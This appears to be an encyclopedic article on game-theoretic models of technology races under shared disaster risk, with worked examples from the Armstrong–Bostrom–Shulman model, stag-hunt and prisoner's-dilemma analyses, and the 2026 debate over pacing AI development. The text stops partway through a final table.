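# Game-theoretic models of technology races under shared disaster risk

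## What a technology race under shared risk is, and the games used to describe it

In a technology race under shared risk, two or more competitors, usually companies or states, each try to be first to build a new technology, and an accident by any one of them would harm them all. Researchers model these races with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of the models date from the past decade or so and concern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but the same structure fits nuclear, biological and military technology. The central question is whether competitors who all fear an accident will still skimp on the precautions that would prevent it.

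### The first atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion's heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled by train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who led the reactor work in Chicago, and that they concluded further experiments were necessary. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that neither the temperature nor the pressure of the explosion would be high enough to ignite the atmosphere. However, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists considered ignition very unlikely but could not rule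 it out.

They detonated the bomb anyway, in the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets shortly beforehand on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. A year after the test, a classified report by Teller and two colleagues set out the reassuring argument that the air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. The measurements came from an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for the purpose in the early 1950s.

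Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) open *Safety Not Guaranteed*, their study of risky races, with this episode, and attribute the decision to go ahead partly to American fear of a German bomb. That fear explains the programme's haste better than it explains the test, since Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity. Most of the physicists also thought the danger was remote. The episode is therefore a weak example of recklessness, but it contains the three elements that the models combine.

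The prize for finishing first was a weapon that could decide a war. Cutting safety would have saved time, because waiting for the fusion measurements would have delayed the test. This is the safety–speed trade-off, the assumption that precautions slow a competitor down, so that cutting them raises its chance of finishing first. A burning atmosphere would have killed Americans, Germans and everybody else, which makes it a shared disaster, an accident that one competitor causes and all of them suffer.

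Less extreme cases have the same structure. Stafford and colleagues write that President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, so that a breakdown in communications could not prevent a response, although he knew this raised the chance of an unintended nuclear war. They also mention pathogens that escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and cyberweapons that criminals stole from the US government and used.

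A real race may lack any of the three elements. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, concede that the first company into a market does not always benefit, since later entrants can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. When being first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. They also note that AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead. Stafford and colleagues accept that the trade-off may sometimes be absent too, because the design that gives a weapon its greatest competitive advantage may also reduce some of the shared risks. They claim only that the two aims conflict often enough to deserve study.

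### How these races differ from patent races

Economists were modelling technology races long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace these models back to Glenn Loury (1979) and to Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980). In those early models each firm decides once how much to invest in research, and the economist studies how market structure affects the speed of invention. Later economists, including Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985, 1987), let firms observe one another's progress and respond to it. A firm may then pre-empt or overtake its rival, or become discouraged and fall back.

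In a patent race, the losing firm forfeits only its investment and the prize. Economists worry about the waste from firms that fall behind, which spend money on research and win nothing. Research creates no common danger in these models, but it does in Fudenberg and Koh's. When the risk of disaster is shared, a careless rival can ruin a competitor that takes every precaution. A competitor can also win the race and lose everything if its own haste causes an accident. Each competitor therefore has reason to care how carefully its rival develops the technology, as well as how fast.

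Economists use the concept of an externality here, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose action produces it. Pollution is the standard example. A company that pays only part of the cost of its accidents will usually spend too little on preventing them. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also benefit from speed, do not compete by abandoning safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and the market have made those companies bear much of the cost of failure. Such remedies work less well for a catastrophe, because the harm may be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and a court can do little after the event.

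A shared disaster is only partly an externality, because whoever causes it suffers too. Each competitor thus has a selfish motive for caution, but a weaker one than the total harm would justify. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, a firm loses only its own future profit in a disaster. They remark that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the losses to society.

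### The payoffs and the five games

A player is anyone who makes a choice in the game, here a company or a state. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything, including the chance of a disaster. In the simplest version, two players each choose either to hold back, which means keeping up their precautions, or to race, which means cutting them. This gives each player four possible outcomes, and game theorists label each with a letter.

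| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Player races | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

T is the payoff for racing against a rival who holds back, and S is the payoff for holding back against a rival who races. Each side receives R if both hold back and P if both race.

A dominant strategy is an option that is best for a player whatever the other player does. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of national defence. Each citizen does better by not contributing, whether or not the others pay, so nobody contributes and the country goes undefended unless the state imposes a tax. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes the result stable, but the players may not like it. A game may have more than one equilibrium, in which case the payoffs alone do not determine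 the outcome.

Which game a race resembles depends on the order in which the players rank the four payoffs.

| Game | Order, best to worst | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Both race, although both would prefer that neither did. |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | Each holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it does not. |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Each wants to race, but would rather give way than have both race. |
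| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Both race, and both prefer this to mutual restraint. |
| Harmony | R above T, and S above P | Both hold back, whatever each expects of the other. |

Two comparisons account for most of the differences between the games in this table. If T exceeds R, a player gains by racing against a rival who holds back, which gives it an offensive motive to race. If P exceeds S, a player loses by holding back against a rival who races, which gives it a defensive motive. The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock have both motives. They differ only in whether the players prefer both stopping to both racing, so a treaty could help in a prisoner's dilemma but not in deadlock. The stag hunt has only the defensive motive, chicken has only the offensive one, and harmony has neither.

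### Rival states

Political scientists adopted these games to explain why two states arm against each other even when war would ruin both. Glenn Snyder applied the prisoner's dilemma and chicken to international politics in 1971, and he and Paul Diesing later reinterpreted crisis bargaining through the structure of payoffs in a book (cited in Oye 1985, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*). Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, discussed the prisoner's dilemma alongside the stag hunt, which is named after a story in Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but any of them may chase a rabbit because he suspects another will. Jervis argued that mutual disarmament can fail in the same way even when every state wants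 it.

Jervis also found officials reasoning this way. In a 1903 memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, W. G. Nicholson of the British army compared the results if Britain alone built a line (T), if Russia alone did (S), and if both did (P). He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never considered the case in which neither side built (R), and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

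How much trust restraint requires can be worked out from the payoffs. Askell and colleagues give the condition, which in the letters used here reads as follows. Let p be the probability that a player assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then the better choice when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

In a prisoner's dilemma no value of p satisfies this, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. In a stag hunt the condition holds once p is greater than (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]. Suppose R, T, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A player should then hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above one half. If S falls from 1 to −2, so that holding back alone becomes much more dangerous, the required probability rises to four fifths, even though both players still prefer that they both hold back.

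Jervis regarded the fear of exploitation, meaning a low S, as the strongest force behind rivalry between states. His example is the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed largely about the size of S. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would remain safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, whereas advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

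In chicken, trust has the opposite effect, because the more certain a player is that its rival will give way, the more it gains by racing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this exception to their general advice that companies should build trust in one another. It is one reason why the type of game must be identified before anyone recommends a remedy. Identifying it is difficult because a change in how harmful the disaster would be can turn one game into another.

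The two-by-two table gives competitors only two options, but real competitors choose how careful to be. Most formal models of races therefore use a safety level, s, that runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The table also describes a single round, while real competitors meet repeatedly. Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma without a fixed end allows cooperation that a single round does not, since a player who cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues agree, but add that very rapid progress in AI could make the race more like a single round.

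### The debate over pacing AI

The question became practical for AI companies in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Pacing here means developing AI no faster than safety knowledge advances. The usual objection is that rivals will overtake any laboratory that slows down. According to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026), Donald Trump has made the same objection about countries, warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. Amodei's answer, in *We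 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), is legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. This description fits a stag hunt at least as well, since in a stag hunt each company would choose restraint if it were sure the other would too. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each company would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, and only an agreement binding both would help. If assurance is what the companies lack, the independent evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company could provide much of it by letting each side see what the other was doing.

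Researchers who have modelled such races disagree about what competitors will do. Some hold that rivalry reduces safety because each competitor that cuts its precautions gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Others argue that a large enough shared danger makes restraint rational, even for selfish players. Still others think fear of disaster cannot stop a race already under way. Researchers who use evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread through a population by imitation, conclude that speed is sometimes the better choice because delaying a useful technology also does harm.

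## The view that rivalry drives safety down: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of the later work on risky races starts from one short model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how careful several teams would be if each wanted to build the first powerful AI and could finish sooner by neglecting precautions. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in the journal *AI & Society*, they said its practical lessons depended on the results holding in more realistic models.

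### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Safety therefore trades off directly against speed, and taking full precautions lowers a team's score by one point.

The model draws each team's capability independently from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A larger µ makes capability matter more relative to safety. If µ is 10, the more capable of two teams will be more than three points ahead on average, and the other cannot close that gap by cutting safety, which gains it at most one point. If µ is 0.1, the teams are nearly equal in capability and the more reckless one will usually win.

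The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A successful winner receives 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a firm considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster.

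In the model, the only drawback of precautions is that they lower a team's chance of winning the race. A team without rivals would choose s = 1 and never cause a disaster, so all the danger in the model comes from rivalry. The model leaves out other reasons real developers may be careless, such as lacking money or not knowing which precautions they need.

### When no team knows its capability

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

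Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its strongest rival. Since every capability between 0 and µ is equally likely, the chance of this is ε/µ, however many rivals there are.

Overtaking that rival changes the team's expected payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of se. The cut is therefore worth (ε/µ) × se. Its cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its victory would now be more likely to end in disaster by ε. That cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

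se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). For example, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. If µ is 2, both teams choose complete safety, and the probability is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium through a series of small cuts, each a response to cuts by others. In the example with 50% risk, a team's best reply to a rival that takes complete precautions is to lower its safety to 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, and further replies approach 0.5. The team that cuts first gains an advantage, which disappears once the other follows. At the end each team still wins half the time, as it did when both were fully careful, but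 its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its precautions to it. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which happens with probability (x/µ)^(n−1). As before, it compares the benefit of a small cut with the added danger if it would have won anyway. The calculation has one more step, because stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety. A rival with one more point of capability is therefore less than one point ahead in score, and a small cut in safety carries a team past more rivals than it would if they were all equally careful. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the gain and the cost are equal when

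e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′).

The solution is s = x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1. A team whose capability is K or more takes complete precautions.

In the model, weaker teams cut safety more. A team that will probably lose gives up little by doing so, since its own carelessness matters only if it wins. A strong team expects to win and therefore to bear the consequences of its own carelessness. The strongest team still wins every time, because the others do not cut safety enough to overtake it.

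The winner's average capability is nµ/(n + 1). Dividing this by K gives the winner's average safety, so the risk of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) as long as µ is at most K. When µ is greater than K, some winners are capable enough to be completely safe, and the risk is K^n/((n + 1)µ^n). For two teams with an enmity of 1, K is 2, and the risk is 67% when µ is 1 and 33% when µ is 2.

### When every team knows every capability

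If all capabilities are public, everything depends on the capability gap, Δ, between the leader and the second team. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the laggard must reduce its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile when

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

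The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as e. More care would let a less careful rival overtake it, and less care would add needless risk. The leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller or its rival is more hostile, because a more hostile rival will accept more danger to avoid losing.

If the lead is 0.1 and the enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.15, which would give it an expected payoff just below 0.15. It can expect 0.15 (0.6 × 0.25) by staying behind, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. The laggard does not win and so cannot cause the disaster, but the leader keeps its safety this low because the laggard would otherwise cut its own safety to win.

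With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1). When µ is below e, the risk is one minus the average lead divided by enmity, or 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ is larger, some leads exceed e, and the extra distance makes the leader no safer. The formula then gains a further term:

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

For two teams with an enmity of 1, the risk is 67% when µ is 1 and 42% when µ is 2.

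### What makes the race more dangerous

The table gives the probability of disaster for several combinations of the three quantities.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
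| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the danger than for forecasting its size. Nobody has measured µ for a real technology, and the risk for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and private information falls from 56% to 4.7% as µ goes from 1 to 4.

A larger µ reduces the risk in all three information cases, because ability then matters more relative to cutting corners. When µ is near 0, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little about µ, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

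Less enmity also makes the race safer, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman see more room to act on it. They propose building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A promise to share the winnings works in the same way, as Bova and colleagues show for a scheme in which AI firms commit part of any enormous profits to good causes.

However, low enmity reduces risk less when capabilities are private. With two teams and µ = 1, an enmity of only 0.01 leaves no risk of disaster in the no-information case and about 1% with public information, but 34% with private information. A team that slowed down alone to be safer could lose to a weaker and even less careful team, so it keeps up its pace even though it hardly minds who wins, as long as the winner is safe.

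Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when each team knows only its own capability, and from zero to 60% when no team knows any capability, including its own. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

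The exception occurs under private information when capability matters a great deal. At µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only low-capability teams take risks, and that such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Extra rivals also make each team less careful. Any team whose capability is below 1.5 cuts its safety when there are two teams, and this threshold rises to 3 when there are five. At µ = 4, the winner falls below the threshold 24% of the time with five teams, against 14% with two. But the best of five teams is usually near the top of that range and cuts only a little, so its average risk there is 17% instead of 33%. Overall, five teams are slightly safer than two at µ = 4. The risks are equal at a µ of about 3.8, where both are about 5%, so for this enmity five teams are safer only in races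 that are already fairly safe. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams, and would consider dividing them only in very specific situations.

Their most surprising claim, made in the abstract, is that the danger increases the more teams know about one another's capabilities and about their own. Having no information is always the safest case, but their formulas contradict the rest of the claim when enmity is low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private information. They acknowledge this exception in the paper's discussion but not in the abstract.

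When µ is large, public information is more dangerous than private information. Under private information, a risky winner can emerge only if every team is weak, which quickly becomes improbable as µ grows. Under public information, a risky winner can emerge whenever the top two teams are close, however capable they are. Real AI companies fall somewhere between the two cases because, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, everyone can test their released models but rivals often cannot see their internal ones.

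### How much depends on the assumptions

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, so a lead of one thousandth is worth as much as a lead of one. This gives closely matched teams a very strong reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add chance to the race. In their two-state version, the chance of winning rises smoothly with the lead in score, and a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how steeply it rises. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of victory if m is 5 and a 99% chance if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

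They prove that any risk in the no-information and private-information cases increases with decisiveness, so the original model describes the most dangerous version of these races. Lower decisiveness can also make public knowledge of capabilities safer than secrecy.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use the atomic bomb as a historical illustration. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and the work was faster and more secret. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry even if the physics had remained uncertain.

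Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. That is reasonable if the danger begins when somebody deploys the finished technology, but not if tests along the way are dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. Each team then suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes less care. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75% in the no-information example with two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1.

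In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory stood to gain. Stafford and colleagues likewise let either competitor cause the disaster. But *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which a developer who ignores safety suffers the disaster alone.

Enmity cannot exceed 1 in the model, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer disaster, but set them aside. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same limit, and Stafford and colleagues make it an explicit condition of their analysis, reasoning that rival leaders would each prefer the other's dominance to nuclear annihilation.

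If the original calculations are extended to enmity above 1, safety continues to fall as enmity rises in the no-information case. With public information, safety does not change. A laggard with an enmity of 1 would already give up every precaution to win, so higher enmity cannot increase the threat to the leader.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, change the scale differently, by giving disaster its own cost, C, which can exceed the benefit of winning. They present this as an advance on earlier models, but the difference is smaller than it seems, because enmity only measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a disaster −10. Rescaling these payoffs so that disaster is worth 0 and victory 1 gives an enmity of one eleventh. For two teams with µ = 1, the 2013 formulas then give a disaster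 risk of zero with no information, 39% with private information and 9% with public information. So a terrible enough disaster also makes teams careful in the original model, except when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'.

Each team also chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams making a series of small cuts to safety, which illustrates how they might reach the equilibrium. The model itself does not include time, so a team cannot become more careful as the danger gets closer, or slow down after seeing a rival do so. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Racing to Ruin* that the model therefore leaves out questions about watching rivals and coordinating with them over time. They replace the single choice with a decision about when to stop, while Stafford and colleagues let states decide repeatedly whether to deploy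 a technology or wait until they understand it better.

The model also assumes that teams can reduce their safety by any amount, however small. If the no-information example with two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1 allowed only two safety levels, 1 and 0.5, each team would expect a payoff of 0.5 if both chose 1 and 0.25 if both chose 0.5. If only one team chose 0.5, it would expect 0.44 and the other 0.13. These payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt, so complete safety for both teams is an equilibrium, and each team does best to choose 1 if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above two thirds. When teams can choose any safety level, that equilibrium disappears, because a team can gain by reducing its safety slightly, to 0.82, while the other remains completely safe.

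Roussel and colleagues use a choice of this kind, in which a state either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They argue that governments decide this way. The description fits a government considering a moratorium better than a company deciding how many weeks to spend testing a model.

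## The view that a large enough shared danger makes restraint rational

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams choose their level of safety on a sliding scale, and a worse disaster makes them more careful. Several later authors give competitors only two options, to race or to hold back, and reach the more hopeful conclusion that if the disaster is bad enough compared with the prize, the race becomes a stag hunt. Competitors then need assurance that others will hold back more than they need punishment.

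### How the cost of disaster changes the game

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two competitors want a prize worth 1. Losing is worth 0, and a disaster lowers each one's payoff by C. If both hold back, there is no danger and each wins half the time. If only one races, it always wins, but it causes a disaster with probability d, which is 10% here. If both race, each wins half the time, and the probability of disaster is D.

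| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | R = 1/2 | S = −dC |
| Player races | T = 1 − d − dC | P = (1 − D)/2 − DC |

If the rival holds back, a player gets 0.9 − 0.1C by racing and 0.5 by holding back, so racing is better only when C, the loss from a disaster, is below 4. If the rival races, the player gets (1 − D)/2 − DC by racing and −0.1C by holding back, where D is the risk of disaster when both race. Racing is then better only when C is below (1 − D)/(2(D − 0.1)), which is 8.5 if D is 15% and 1.75 if D is 30%.

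| Cost of disaster (C) | Game if D is 15% | Game if D is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.75 to 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| 4 to 8.5 | Stag hunt | Harmony |
| Above 8.5 | Harmony | Harmony |

When D is 15%, joining a race already under way adds only five percentage points of risk and gives the player an even chance of the prize. A player may therefore join a race it would not have started, which makes the game a stag hunt. When D is 30%, joining adds twenty points, and a player with C above 1.75 would rather let its rival win. If C is also below 4, the game is chicken.

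In this example the dividing line is D = 2d. If each racer has its own independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, D is 19%, just under the line, and the game is a stag hunt only when C is between 4 and 4.5. If a second racer adds no danger, a player whose rival is racing faces the same expected harm whether or not it joins, so even an enormous C gives it no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its pessimistic argument on this cancellation.

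A larger C also lowers the trust a player needs in its rival in a stag hunt. With D at 15%, a player should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival holding back above 64% when C is 5, 38% when C is 6, and 6% when C is 8.

C is another way of expressing enmity, since an enmity of e corresponds to C = 1/e − 1. A state that considers defeat as bad as the disaster therefore has C = 0, and in this example it always races.

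Some researchers assign each kind of situation its own game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The example shows that the same race can be any of these three games, depending on C and D.

### A choice between two national programmes

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries such as the United States and China would speed up their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline programme or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and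 receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

If both countries choose the same programme, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both countries choosing the baseline is an equilibrium, and so is both accelerating. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt.

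Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. The gain from accelerating alone is then 2, so mutual restraint becomes possible once c exceeds 2. A country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least the gain divided by c. That threshold is 80% if c is 2.5 and 25% if c is 8.

No value of c deters a country whose rival accelerates, because that country bears c whether or not it accelerates too. This result assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if it did. They also dismiss chicken as unrealistic, since in their model it would require the careful country to be more likely to win. In the illustrative example above, chicken requires only that the second country to accelerate add more danger than the first. Their model also has both countries bear c when the careful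 one finishes first, which overstates the danger if only the finished technology can cause a disaster.

### Races that last

In their second version, the race continues for an unknown number of rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, there will be nine rounds of interim returns on average. For countries that each stick to one programme, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

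c + 9 × (interim return from joint restraint − interim return from accelerating alone) > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If joint restraint earns higher interim returns per round than accelerating alone, even a small c may be enough to make restraint rational. But a country that accelerates alone may well earn more, because it has better products to sell. In the example where the gain from accelerating alone is 2, an extra interim return of 0.5 per round for the accelerating country would raise the c needed for restraint from 2 to 6.5.

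Countries can also base their choices on what has happened before. Abraham and colleagues examine a strategy called a grim trigger, under which both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If AGI is far enough away, this sustains restraint as long as each country earns more per round when both hold back than when both race. The threat works only if each country can detect that the other has accelerated. It also fails if both countries know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a country that races in the final round, so both race then, which removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

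Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that repeated play makes competition worse. In his basic model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike also worsen the competition. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. The two RAND papers agree that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible, but a long race promotes it only under some payoffs.

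Fudenberg and Koh find a similar middle ground for two firms that can change their speed at any moment. In their model, a firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' maximum speed. Racing beyond what is safe creates a hazard rate, a chance of disaster per unit of time. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, each firm's rate of profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing.

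If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − g)α, a race in which both firms always go at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk equivalent to a constant hazard rate of 0.9 and a firm slightly ahead of a rival who never slows down. Per unit of its current profit, the firm can expect 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up. The difference of about 1.5% makes racing the better reply, although both firms would be better off if both paced.

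### Superintelligence as a stag hunt

Other authors try to show that the arguments for racing in fact favour restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that, if both hold, the race is extremely dangerous.

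A superintelligence that could defeat every army would also end nuclear deterrence, so a rival state might attack the project before it was finished. On this view, only three things could prevent such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rival might expect to win, which implies a close contest that leaves no time for safety.

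Losing control of a superintelligence powerful enough to give a country a decisive advantage would be disastrous, and it would be more likely if capabilities grew as fast as that advantage requires. Even if the system stayed under control, it could end democracy in the country that built it, because the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over everybody else.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that cooperates alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so, which supports their claim that verification "could be far from perfect". But the threshold is this low because the example values racing alone at a fifth of mutual restraint, and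 an advocate of racing would reject that valuation.

A state could rationally race despite a danger to all humanity. In one example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. The United States therefore builds, because building carries the smaller chance of the worst outcome. An agreement would change the decision if it lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%. A large shared danger is therefore not enough to make restraint rational for a state that considers defeat equally bad. The state also needs confidence that its rival will stop.

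In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with payoffs that represent the case for racing and revise them as they add arguments. They ask readers to focus on the ranking of the payoffs, not their size.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
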